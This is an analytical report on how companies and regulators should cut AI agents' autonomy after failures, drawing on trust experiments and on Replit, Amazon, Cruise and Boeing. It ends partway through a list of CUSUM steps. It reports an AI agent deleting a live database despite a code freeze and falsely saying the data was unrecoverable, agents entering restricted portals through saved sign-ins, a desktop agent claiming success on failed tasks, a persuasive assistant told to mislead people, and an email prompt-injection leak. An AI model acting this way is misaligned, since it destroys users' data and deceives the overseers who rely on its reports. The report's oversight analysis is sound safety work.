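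People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to begin wary and build up trust. In the fourth experiment, which always gave feedback, 83% of those who disagreed with the AI adviser in the first conversation switched to its answer. The researchers conclude that trust in language models "starts high and is lost rather than gained". That is nearly right, but the 83% is a little inflated because the adviser was arguing for the correct answer in most of those conversations. In a fairer comparison, a perfect record raised the switching rate from 74% to 90%, so a good record helped somewhat, though there wasn't much room for it to help more.

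People relied on the assistants less after errors, but many still followed them. In the first experiment, switching fell from 77% to 54% over four conversations with the assistant that was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% with the one that was never right. By the end, people rated the never-right assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still adopted its answer to the final question. That question had only two possible answers, so anyone who had noticed that the assistant was always wrong had good reason to pick the other one.

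Participants were also bad at working out why the assistant was wrong. When it had never been right, they thought honest errors were about as likely an explanation as the true one, that someone had instructed it to mislead them. People can hardly forgive a harmful choice less than an error if they can't tell the two apart.

The fourth experiment replaced some of the AI advisers with other participants. An AI adviser with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people on the final question, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%. This fits the claim of Dietvorst and colleagues that people react more strongly to a machine's errors than to a person's, but it is an unusual form of aversion, because the AI with the poor record was still about as persuasive as the human with the perfect one. The label "machine" can't explain the difference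 either, because nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, and about half of those with a human thought it was an AI. The human advisers may have argued badly, even for correct answers.

These experiments probably exaggerate how easily an AI system could mislead a professional reviewer. Participants earned nothing for being right, most were undergraduates, and the questions were hard enough that they got only about half right on their own. The assistant was also trying to persuade them, whereas an agent that makes an ordinary mistake isn't. But people who rated themselves experts in a subject were no better at resisting the assistant. A hint with no argument persuaded far fewer people than a conversation did, so an agent that explains its plans fluently may win approval for bad plans too.

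### What decides how strongly people react

The findings on algorithm aversion and those of Jones and colleagues come from different situations, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The differences that seem to matter most are whether people see the failure, how confident they are in their own judgment, and what they could use instead.

Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true answer after every forecast, so nobody could miss an error, but people miss many errors in ordinary use. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements by a language model. Of the 187 who used language models, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss of trust and 31% a significant one.

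Both the 49% and the 31% are hard to interpret. Only 68% of users had knowingly encountered a hallucination, so many of those whose trust was unchanged may have had nothing to react to, and others were already sceptical. Some of those who lost trust did so during the survey, when they read its example of a hallucination. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The survey also relied on self-reports, and some people who said they checked everything admitted elsewhere that they accepted the model's summaries uncritically. It recruited people through a university, LinkedIn and e-mail in the winter of 2024–25, so it can't give a reliable rate for users in general. It does show that learning about an error can shake the trust of someone who has been exposed to such errors for months.

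Even when people notice an assistant's error, they may not trust it less. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who got no feedback were persuaded of false answers much less often than of true ones in the early conversations (48% against 81%), so they often sensed that something was wrong. But they didn't conclude that the assistant was unreliable, and on the final question they followed it as readily as anyone else. They seem to have needed someone to confirm that they had been right.

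Confidence makes people harder to mislead. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who were right but only 50% confident, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Dietvorst and colleagues saw a related effect when they paid participants for forecasts that were only roughly right. Participants became more confident in their own forecasts, stayed about as confident in the model's, and bet on the model less. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the experiments on AI assistants, where 45% of people's answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

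People also abandon a machine more readily when they have something to replace it with. Dietvorst and colleagues offered people a choice between a model and a human forecaster, and people seemed more willing to drop the model when they were the human forecaster. By contrast, someone who is unsure about a physics question has only a guess to fall back on. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same team, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. An engineer who can edit an agent's plan may likewise be less inclined to stop using the agent after a mistake than one who can only accept or reject the plan.

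The deleted customer records at the hypothetical company would meet all three conditions for a strong reaction, because everyone saw the damage, the engineers were sure it was wrong, and they could do clean-ups by hand. None of the conditions would hold if the agent had instead left a subtle security hole in a library that nobody on the team knew well.

### When the reviewer is another AI system

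AI reviewers, such as those at Meta and PyTorch, do a growing share of review without human involvement. An AI reviewer still has to decide how much to check, even though it doesn't get tired. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures that decision with a game in which checking costs money and misplaced trust can be fatal.

Four agents have to assemble a four-part password, and each holds the puzzle for one part. In each round an agent can pass, pay a coin to check another agent's puzzle, or submit a password. If the password is right, all surviving agents escape with their remaining coins. If it is wrong, the agent that submitted it dies. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents run the same language model and the fourth follows a script, so Chen can choose in which games the scripted agent gives a wrong answer. The others can only infer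 the mistake from conflicting answers or a failed password.

An agent that skips a check is relying on its partners to be right. Some models check more than others by default, so Chen compares each model with a copy that has no memory of earlier games. If the model with memory checks less, the difference counts as learned trust.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only | Share of checks aimed at the partner: no memory → after the failure |
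| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% → 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% → 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% → 22% |

The four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60–85% when they had a partner that was always right. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checks by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly cut them at all. The count covers checks on the whole team, so part of the drop reflects trust in the other copies of the same model.

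After the partner failed once, in the first game, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking as much as if it had no memory, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked no more than it did with a perfect partner. When the partner failed twice after three good games, both Claude models checked more, with Opus rising from 1.3 to 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet from 2.2 to 2.9.

Chen finds that trust recovered more slowly than it formed. A partner with a clean record was checked less within a few games, but after an early failure, most models' checking had not fully come back down by the end of the eleven-game run. People show the same pattern, though trust based on a simple tally of successes and failures would also recover slowly.

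Two failures in a row did more lasting damage to trust than two failures spread apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner after wrong answers in games 1 and 2, compared with 24% after wrong answers in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, so the clustering changed whom the models checked. Chen suggests that adjacent failures, unlike scattered ones, form a story that "D is unreliable", where D is the partner. The agents had to infer who was to blame from indirect signs, so a simpler explanation may be that a second failure straight after the first made this easier.

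Chen also divides the models by which agents they checked after a failure. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the culprit, while the Claude models spread theirs over the whole team. This affects how widely one agent's failure will slow down the others. But the difference looks more like one of degree, since both Claude models did single out the culprit after two failures in a row and may only have needed more evidence.

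More suspicion didn't make the agents safer in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and survived least often, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. Delays carry a severe penalty in the game, but a software company can usually let a plan wait a few hours. Chen also ran each condition only five to ten times per model, with simple arithmetic puzzles and a partner that never adapted, so the differences between individual models are tentative.

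Reacting to a failure is also easier than reacting by the right amount. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven mostly newer models on 324 scenarios with stated probabilities and costs, so the best decision at every step could be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of scenarios. The other six did so in 57–82%.

The models sometimes tested partners when they shouldn't have and sometimes failed to test when they should have. In 32 scenarios the best first move was to skip a paid test of a partner, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In about half of the 32, no test result could have lowered later costs. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped a worthwhile test in 8 of 42 cases. In another scenario, Sonnet and Gemini moved to a more protective contract after a partner failed, but they chose too much protection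 after both successes and failures.

Companies can't fix this just by giving an AI reviewer better statistics. When Chu and Huang supplied the exact probabilities that a partner was reliable, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes and made three new ones. A real reviewer also has to estimate the probabilities and losses that these scenarios provide, so even a near-perfect score is weak evidence of how well a model would judge an unfamiliar agent's plans.

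### Overreacting to each failure and still trusting too much

A team can overreact to every failure it sees and still trust its agent too much. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the agent's plans contains a real mistake, and that the engineers find out about only a tenth of these. Over 1,000 plans they see one failure and what look like 999 successes. Even if they give the failure three times the weight of a success, as in the tally model of trust, their trust settles near

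999 / (999 + 3) ≈ 99.7%,

when the true success rate is 99%. They believe that the agent fails less than a third as often as it does.

Cutting review makes this worse, because review is one way people discover failures. If the engineers check half as much and find half as many mistakes, the same calculation gives about 99.85%. The agent looks better although it hasn't changed, and the company has another argument for cutting review. AI reviewers could get into the same loop if they stop checking a partner with a clean record.

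Underreaction to unseen failures is therefore as real a design problem as overreaction to visible ones, and a rule that only calms people down after incidents would not fix it. The company also needs to find hidden mistakes, for example by thoroughly checking a random sample of finished plans, and tell the engineers what it finds.

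## What have companies and regulators done after a failure?

After well-publicised failures, companies and regulators have mostly removed one permission or added checks to one kind of work, and left the rest of the system's autonomy unchanged. Amazon reportedly began to require two reviewers for changes to its most important shopping systems. The software company Replit barred its coding agent from customers' live databases. California went further and banned the robotaxi company Cruise from running its cars without a human at the wheel. Outside AI, the US aviation regulator took away some of the aircraft maker Boeing's authority and later gave part of it back.

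| Case | What set off the response | What changed | The earlier record | How authority came back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, 2026 | Several outages within days | Reportedly, two reviewers for changes to 335 systems | No reported role | Reportedly, after 90 days |
| Replit, 2025 | One deleted database | The agent can no longer alter live databases | No role | It has not |
| Cruise, 2023 | A crash and an incomplete account of it | No driverless cars in California | Did not prevent suspension | Never |
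| Boeing, 2019 and 2022 | Two fatal crashes, then production faults | The regulator certified each new 737 MAX and 787 itself | Other models kept their status | Partly, in 2025 |

These cases became public because people died or were injured, millions of orders failed, or the customer had a large audience. A company that quietly tightened review after a near miss, or did nothing, wouldn't be in the table. So the cases show some possible responses, but not how common each one is.

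### Amazon and the disputed role of AI

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026. The worst, on 5 March, lasted about six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report based on internal documents, says it led to 6.3 million lost orders, compared with 120,000 for an outage three days earlier.

What happened next is disputed. The Financial Times reported that a document prepared for a meeting on 10 March named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the newspaper also reported that the reference was removed before the meeting. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a new rule, also reported by the Financial Times, that would require junior and mid-level engineers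 to have a more senior engineer sign off their AI-assisted changes.

Amazon rejected much of this in a public statement. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting a user's error spread further than it should have. It also said that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, that its cloud business was not involved, and that the meeting was a routine weekly one. It added that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims.

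The two sides contradict each other on the sign-off rule, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. They may disagree less about the facts of the wiki incident than about how to describe its cause. A tool gave bad advice, a person acted on it, and nothing stopped the result from spreading. Amazon counts this as a human error that its systems amplified, but someone else could reasonably blame the AI tool or whoever left the wiki out of date. Such disputes complicate any trigger that depends on counting AI failures.

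Business Insider reports a different measure at Amazon, a 90-day "code safety reset". It imposed stricter rules on about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that can directly affect customers. Despite the name, it didn't reset anyone's track record. NDTV relays that engineers had to get two people to review their work, record the change in an internal approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction" and promised more durable safeguards in parallel, some using AI agents.

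Amazon's denial and the report of the reset can both be true. As reported, the reset applied to changes in critical systems whether a person or an AI tool had written them, so it was not a special approval rule for AI. Amazon did not mention the reset in its public statement.

If the reported figures are right, it made sense to base the rule on what a change could break rather than on who wrote it. According to the internal documents, a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process caused the 5 March outage. That outage accounts for 98% of the orders lost on the two days. AI tools reportedly contributed to the much smaller outage of 2 March, but a rule that covered only AI-assisted changes might have missed the change that caused the larger one.

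The drawback is that two people have to read each change. Roytburg reports that Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January 2026, so it may have had few reviewers to spare. Even with enough people, two reviewers who each assume the other is reading carefully may catch little more than one would.

The reset would have ended in early June if it began around the time of the meeting. The reports from March mention no test that the systems had to pass first, so the return of authority apparently depended on the date rather than on evidence. The reports also don't say whether any of the controls would become permanent.

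Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the reset as a large-scale experiment in bringing back human and procedural checks. Learning anything from this experiment would be very hard, because it had no comparison group and began straight after an unusually bad week. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, counts four high-severity incidents in that week. If such incidents occur at random about once a month, Amazon could expect roughly three in the next 90 days even if it changed nothing. The weekly rate would fall from 4 to about 0.23, and this 94% drop would make the reset look highly effective.

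This problem affects almost every response to an incident, since companies seldom tighten their rules when nothing has gone wrong. To find out whether extra review works, a company would have to apply it to some comparable systems and not others, or count how many dangerous changes the added reviewers stopped.

### Replit and the permission that stayed withdrawn

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin had spent nine days building. Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to the agent. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software companies. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Before the deletion, Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which meant nothing should be changed, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

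The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, a second failure that could have been worse than the first. He restored the data himself. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked after getting empty results from the database. There is little reason to rely on that explanation, since the agent had just been wrong about the backups.

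On 20 July, two days after Lemkin's public post, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (SFist, 2025). He said the company had started over the weekend to separate development databases, where the agent and its user experiment, from production databases, which hold a live app's data. Until then, a Replit app had used one database for both, and Lemkin had not known this.

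The Stack quotes Masad as saying that Replit was working on staging environments, which are realistic copies of an app for testing changes, and that it already had backups that could restore a whole project with one click. Masad also promised a mode in which users could discuss plans with the agent without risking their code. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separated databases as a beta release, so the main protection reached some users quickly but was not finished. The planning mode took about seven weeks, appearing in Replit's (2025) list of new features on 5 September.

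The restriction is still in place. Replit says in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent can view live data only through a read-only copy.

The agent can still affect a live database indirectly. It can change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and Replit applies such changes to the live database when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy, and waits for the user's approval. On the autonomy ladder, the agent has dropped to level 1 for the structure of the live database, and it can't edit the data there. But a user who approves a change without reading it could lose a column of customer records.

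Replit applied the same restriction to customers whose agents had never deleted anything, without weighing the agent's track record. That seems right, because the main cause was a setup those customers shared with Lemkin, in which the agent could reach live data while it experimented. Customers who had not had an accident under that setup had mostly been lucky.

It also makes sense that Replit never restored the permission, because the agent can do nearly all of its useful work on the development database. The hypothetical company whose agent deleted customer records could similarly let the agent propose deletions but never carry them out.

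By separating databases, Replit greatly reduced the damage its agent could do by ignoring one kind of instruction, but it did not make the agent more likely to follow instructions. SaaStr complained that nobody could enforce a true code freeze on Replit, and that even a planning mode would not quite do it. An agent that ignores an instruction not to touch a database might also ignore an instruction not to send an email or change a price, and separating databases would not prevent either.

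Replit took until 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the incident, to shut down the last of its shared databases. Under an older system, a copy of a Replit app used the same database as the original, and so did the published versions of both apps.

The Stack considered the affair overblown because backups existed and Lemkin had accepted the agent's claim about them. The final harm was modest, but the loss would have been permanent in practice if the agent's message had persuaded him to stop looking. A company shouldn't assume that every customer will be as persistent when it sets an agent's permissions.

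### Cruise: the crash and the disclosure

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She was seriously injured but survived.

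The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars in the state, suspended Cruise's two driverless permits on 24 October, one for testing and one for public use. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the state required a person in the car but did not ban the technology.

In its order, the DMV judged that Cruise's vehicles were not safe for public operation, and that they might respond to a collision with a pedestrian in a way that put the person at risk of further injury. It also accused Cruise of misrepresenting information about the safety of its cars. According to the order, Cruise met officials on 3 October and showed them video that ended at the first stop, without telling them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency, and received the full video on 13 October.

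Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the DMV the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that staff had planned to play the video in meetings with regulators without explaining it. Poor internet connections had sometimes interfered with the video, and nobody had pointed out the dragging, the firm found. It did not conclude that Cruise had intended to deceive regulators, but it harshly criticised the company's leadership and its attitude towards regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report about the crash to the national road-safety regulator.

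It is hard to tell how much of the suspension was due to the crash and how much to the incomplete disclosure. The DMV acted three weeks after the crash and eleven days after it received the full video. That video revealed both the omission and, for the first time, how badly the car had behaved, so the timing fits either explanation.

The previous August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed. The department was evidently willing to respond to a worrying crash with less than a suspension. But the October crash injured someone much more seriously, so the omission may not explain the whole difference in response.

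The omission would have justified a strong response even if the crash had been milder. A regulator relies on a company for much of what it knows about the company's cars. If the company leaves the most important fact out of one account, the regulator has reason to doubt its other accounts, including those that make up its earlier track record. The software fault alone would not have invalidated all the evidence from Cruise's millions of driverless miles, but doubts about its reporting affect every mile for which Cruise was the main source.

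The same applies inside a company when an AI agent logs its own work. If the agent deletes records and logs the deletion correctly, engineers can still learn from its old logs. If it leaves the deletion out, they have to check those logs against an independent source.

The DMV set no end date for the suspension. It told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement and said it would not approve an application until the company had met the department's requirements. Reinstatement was therefore supposed to depend on evidence that Cruise had met them. Within days of the order, Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country. It also recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits in California.

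The suspension was probably only one cause of Cruise's collapse, since General Motors was also losing a great deal of money on robotaxis. But a temporary suspension can become permanent for a company that can't afford to wait. This gives regulators a reason to want milder options and companies a reason to avoid reporting failures to regulators.

### California's steps short of suspension

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that let the DMV restrict the size of a company's fleet, where its cars drive, how fast they go and in what weather, whenever public safety requires it. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes these as targeted restrictions. Some of the rules took effect immediately, and others will follow in stages.

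The DMV needed Cruise's agreement to halve the company's fleet in August 2023. Under the new rules, it can order such a limit and tailor it to the problem. If a company's cars misjudge distances in fog, for example, the DMV can bar them from driving in fog but still let them carry passengers on clear days.

The rules should also alert the department to more of the minor failures, because injuries alone give it few cases to go on and it learns of each one too late. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies must report system failures, hard braking and cars that become stuck, as well as collisions.

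Under one provision, local emergency officials can temporarily ban driverless cars from an area, such as around a fire, without blaming any company. Companies must direct cars already inside to leave within two minutes of receiving the officials' message. The ban ends with the emergency, and no company has to prove that its cars have improved. Regulators may restrict or suspend the permit of a company that violates the ban.

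The new restrictions would not have addressed every problem in the Cruise case. A speed limit would have done little about a car that dragged someone at 7 miles per hour, and a smaller fleet would have made a repeat less frequent without making any single car safer. Limits on where the cars drive, or in what weather, would not have addressed Cruise's incomplete account to regulators. The DMV therefore still needs the power to suspend, though it will probably need to use it less often.

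### Boeing and a partial return of authority

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers do part of its work. Boeing employees had the authority to issue airworthiness certificates on the FAA's behalf, each confirming that a particular aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. An AI agent that approves its own low-risk changes has similar delegated authority.

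Boeing 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In November 2019 the FAA told Boeing that the agency would issue the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX itself. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. Boeing could still issue certificates for its other models, so the FAA did not treat a failure in one model as a reason to withdraw Boeing's authority over all of them.

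Boeing got part of the authority back almost six years after losing it. On 26 September 2025, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA based the decision on a review of Boeing's production quality and said the change would let its inspectors spend more time watching production.

Having Boeing and the FAA certify aircraft in alternating weeks is a clever arrangement. The aircraft all come off the same production lines, so a difference in the faults found could show that one side is checking less carefully. Alternating also limits how many aircraft pass without an FAA inspection if Boeing's standards slip. A company could do the same with an AI agent by having engineers review its plans only every other week, though the company would have to make sure the agent couldn't save its risky plans for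 the weeks without review.

The FAA's last point, about inspectors' time, deserves more attention. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing. The aircraft was a few months old, and the FAA had itself issued the final certificate for every new 737 MAX since 2019. Interior fittings hid the place where the bolts should have been, so a check of the finished aircraft was unlikely to reveal the fault. An inspector watching the repair work in the factory would have had a much better chance of finding it.

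The FAA had withdrawn Boeing's authority over the final step, but an important weakness lay earlier in production. In response to the panel's failure, the FAA capped monthly 737 MAX production and increased inspections in the factory. A company can make the same mistake when it brings back human approval at the last step of an AI agent's work. The reviewer sees a tidy summary of a plan, but the fault may lie in the data or instructions that produced it.

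The comparison between Boeing and an AI agent is limited because Boeing's organisation changes over years, while a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight. Six years may have been reasonable for a factory culture, but it would be far too long for a software agent if engineers can find and test the fault in a week.

### How long caution lasts

Organisations often tighten their rules after a serious failure and let them loosen later. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that an organisation focuses on safety after a serious error, gradually shifts its attention back to other goals, and repeats the cycle after another serious error.

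After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its seven astronauts, NASA redesigned the faulty part and reorganised its safety oversight. Columbia broke up seventeen years later. The board that investigated found "echoes of Challenger", because managers had again grown used to a known fault that earlier flights had survived. But the board also thought that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the first accident, so the agency may have failed to learn from Challenger rather than forgotten what it learned.

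Individual trust and an organisation's rules can change at different speeds, so this need not contradict the laboratory finding that trust returns slowly after a failure. An engineer who watched an agent delete customer records may remain wary for years. Meanwhile, the manager who pays for the extra review sees the expense every week, and the next manager may know about the incident only from a document.

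As agents improve, people are more likely to forget past failures, because the failures are further apart. At 50 plans a day, an agent that does serious damage once in 5,000 plans will do so about every 100 working days, and everyone will remember the last time. If a new model cuts the rate to one in 50,000, the average gap grows to 1,000 working days, or about four years. By then, many of the engineers who saw the last failure will have left.

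Pressure to use more AI continues during the cautious period. In October 2026, seven months after the outages, Terkowitz (2026) published *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to Amazon's engineers. In it, Amazon's engineering leaders urged engineers to apply AI in their daily work as soon as possible and predicted that AI would be "at the center of software engineering practice". They acknowledged that some teams had measured the use of AI tools or the number of code changes. They called those measures deeply flawed, but said that the measures correlated well with the results that matter.

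The memo doesn't show that Amazon forgot the outages, since a company can use much more AI and still guard its critical systems carefully. But a second reviewer will be hard to defend if managers measure the number of changes every week, because that number doesn't capture the disasters the reviewer prevents. Terkowitz and colleagues say they would rather measure long-term outcomes, but admit that these are delayed and difficult to isolate.

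Replit's September 2025 release introduced the planning mode, one of the safeguards it had promised, but also extended the agent to work on "any codebase". The ban on altering live databases stayed in place. That may be because it is a technical barrier, which takes no daily effort and remains until somebody decides to remove it, whereas extra human review can lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

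## What should trigger a cut in autonomy?

A company should base cuts in autonomy on what an agent did and what that could have caused, as well as on the damage that followed. It needs at least two triggers, because a trigger that responds only to single alarming events will miss a slow decline, and one that only adds up ordinary failures will respond too late to a disaster. When people disagree about what caused an incident, the company can make a temporary cut while they investigate.

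### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One severe outcome | Disasters that somebody notices | Dangerous acts that happened to do no damage | Few, though the damage may turn out to be someone else's fault |
| A near miss | Dangerous acts that luck or a safeguard stopped | Near misses that nobody records | Many, unless someone estimates how likely and how bad the harm was |
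| A forbidden act | Breaches of a clear rule, harmful or not | Dangers that nobody foresaw | Few if the rule is narrow, many if it is broad |
| A failure rate over a window | Frequent, modest failures | Rare disasters | Depends on the limit: 8% of windows in the example below |
| A slow decline in quality | Many small failures spread over time | Sudden disasters | Depends on the limit: one in about 2,000 tasks in the example below |

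A company that waits for severe damage before cutting an agent's autonomy will act late. Suppose an agent sometimes deletes files without checking whether anyone still uses them, and one in ten of these deletions destroys something important. On average, the agent will make nine careless deletions before the one that makes the company act.

A ban on certain acts doesn't have this problem. In September 2026, the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent got into government health portals. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt this incident offline and tested agents based on five current models. In 14 of 15 runs, the agent used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area. A log can show that an agent entered without permission, even if it damaged nothing.

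But people can only ban actions whose harm they foresee. In 62 of the 72 incidents with real harm in the same study, there was no attacker, and the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard. Nobody would forbid a coding agent to run tests, yet running the tests wiped the live database in the researchers' reconstruction of the Replit incident. A broader ban, such as a ban on changing any database, would catch more of these cases but would also interrupt a lot of harmless work.

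A failure rate over a window has a different weakness, because small samples are noisy. Suppose a company accepts a 1% failure rate, counts failures in blocks of 100 tasks, and cuts autonomy after three failures in one block. An agent that really fails 1% of the time will trigger a cut in about 8% of blocks, and one that fails twice as often will trigger it in only 32%. With blocks of 1,000 tasks and a cut after 15 failures, false alarms stay at about 8% of blocks, and the company catches the worse agent about 90% of the time. At 50 tasks a day, though, each block takes 20 working days.

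### Why damage is not enough

The Replit reconstruction shows how much an outcome can depend on luck. Wang and colleagues built two copies of the same software project, one whose tests used the live database and one whose tests used a temporary database. The agents wiped live data in about half of their runs on the first copy and in none of the 15 runs on the second. An agent that runs the tests without checking which database they use is equally careless in both copies, but it destroys live data only in the first.

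Chance also affects whether an agent does harm when the hazard is the same. Across the reconstructed incidents, the five models did the reported harm in 18–33% of runs, compared with at most 1% with the hazard removed. These averages mix incidents where nearly every run went wrong with others where few did. Still, an agent that gets past a hazard once may well fail the next time, so the company learns less from one harmless run than it might think.

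Because of outcome bias, a company that relies on its engineers' reactions will tend to ignore the harmless runs. A written trigger can correct for this only if it covers acts that did no damage.

Many definitions of an AI incident exclude near misses. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), the OECD's definition requires harm, although near misses can also be a valuable source of learning. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) includes both harmful incidents and near misses in its 487 records but classifies them separately. It lists the Replit deletion as realised harm. In another case, an experiment showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. The registry lists this as a demonstrated capability because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

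The distinction is useful for counting victims, but companies shouldn't use it to decide whether to cut an agent's autonomy. If a company's own security team shows that an email can make its agent leak customer data, the company has good reason to restrict the agent that day.

### The case for counting only damage

The best argument for waiting for damage before cutting autonomy is that people can usually agree on whether it happened, for example by counting the missing records. Identifying a near miss requires a judgement about what would have happened, and the people who make it often have an interest in the answer. An engineer who depends on the agent might point out that there were backups, while one who never wanted it might say that the company nearly failed. Engineers may also stop reporting near misses if they lose the agent's help each time they do.

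The agent's own account is of little use in settling this. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that operates a desktop computer. It failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success at the end of 64 of them. They found no evidence of deliberate deception, but a near-miss rule that relied on such an agent to report its own mistakes would rarely take effect. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by having a program inspect the final state of the files and databases, so even when studying causes, they measure harm by its results.

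All this is a good reason to let severe damage trigger a cut without further argument, but not to require damage for every cut, because knowing that records are gone doesn't establish that the agent was at fault. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name. Two more records conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline said that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error. Amazon and the press also agreed that outages had occurred but disagreed about AI's role in them.

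A company can often establish what an agent did as easily as it can establish the damage. If it records commands somewhere the agent can't alter, the log will show whether the agent sent a delete command to the live database. The company needs judgement only to assess what the command could have caused, and it can make that easier by deciding in advance what matters, such as whether the act was reversible, how many customers it could have affected, and whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm.

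Nuclear regulators do this much more precisely. For its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes an event at a power plant, such as a loss of outside electricity, and calculates the probability that it could have led to reactor core damage. A probability of at least one in a million generally makes the event a "precursor", and at least one in a thousand makes it a significant one.

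Most reported events turn out to be minor. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, says that US plants filed 165 event reports in 2024 and that staff analysed 24 of them in detail. The year's final list had ten precursors, one of which had no event report. In one event that did not make the list, an operator at the Watts Bar plant closed the wrong valve while a second cooling line was out for maintenance, which left both lines unavailable. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and inspectors rated the event as having very low safety significance.

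Hunter also finds that two of the 74 precursors from the past decade account for about 65% of the total risk. If risk is spread as unevenly across near misses with AI agents, a company that counts them all equally will put most of its effort into those that carry little of the risk.

An AI company has no comparable model of its own systems, but it can rerun the event. Wang and colleagues' AI agents built the reconstructions for an average of $3.28 each. After a near miss, a company could give its agent the same task many times in a safe copy of the original environment and count how often it causes harm. A few harmful runs would show that the danger was real. A handful of reruns can't establish that the agent is safe, though, because 15 harmless runs are still compatible with a harm rate of up to about 20%.

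### Adding up small failures

Some agents get worse without any one event that would alarm anybody. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which industrial statisticians have used since the 1950s, detects this kind of change. It works in four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable failure rate and a worse rate that would call for action. In this example they are 1% and 2%.
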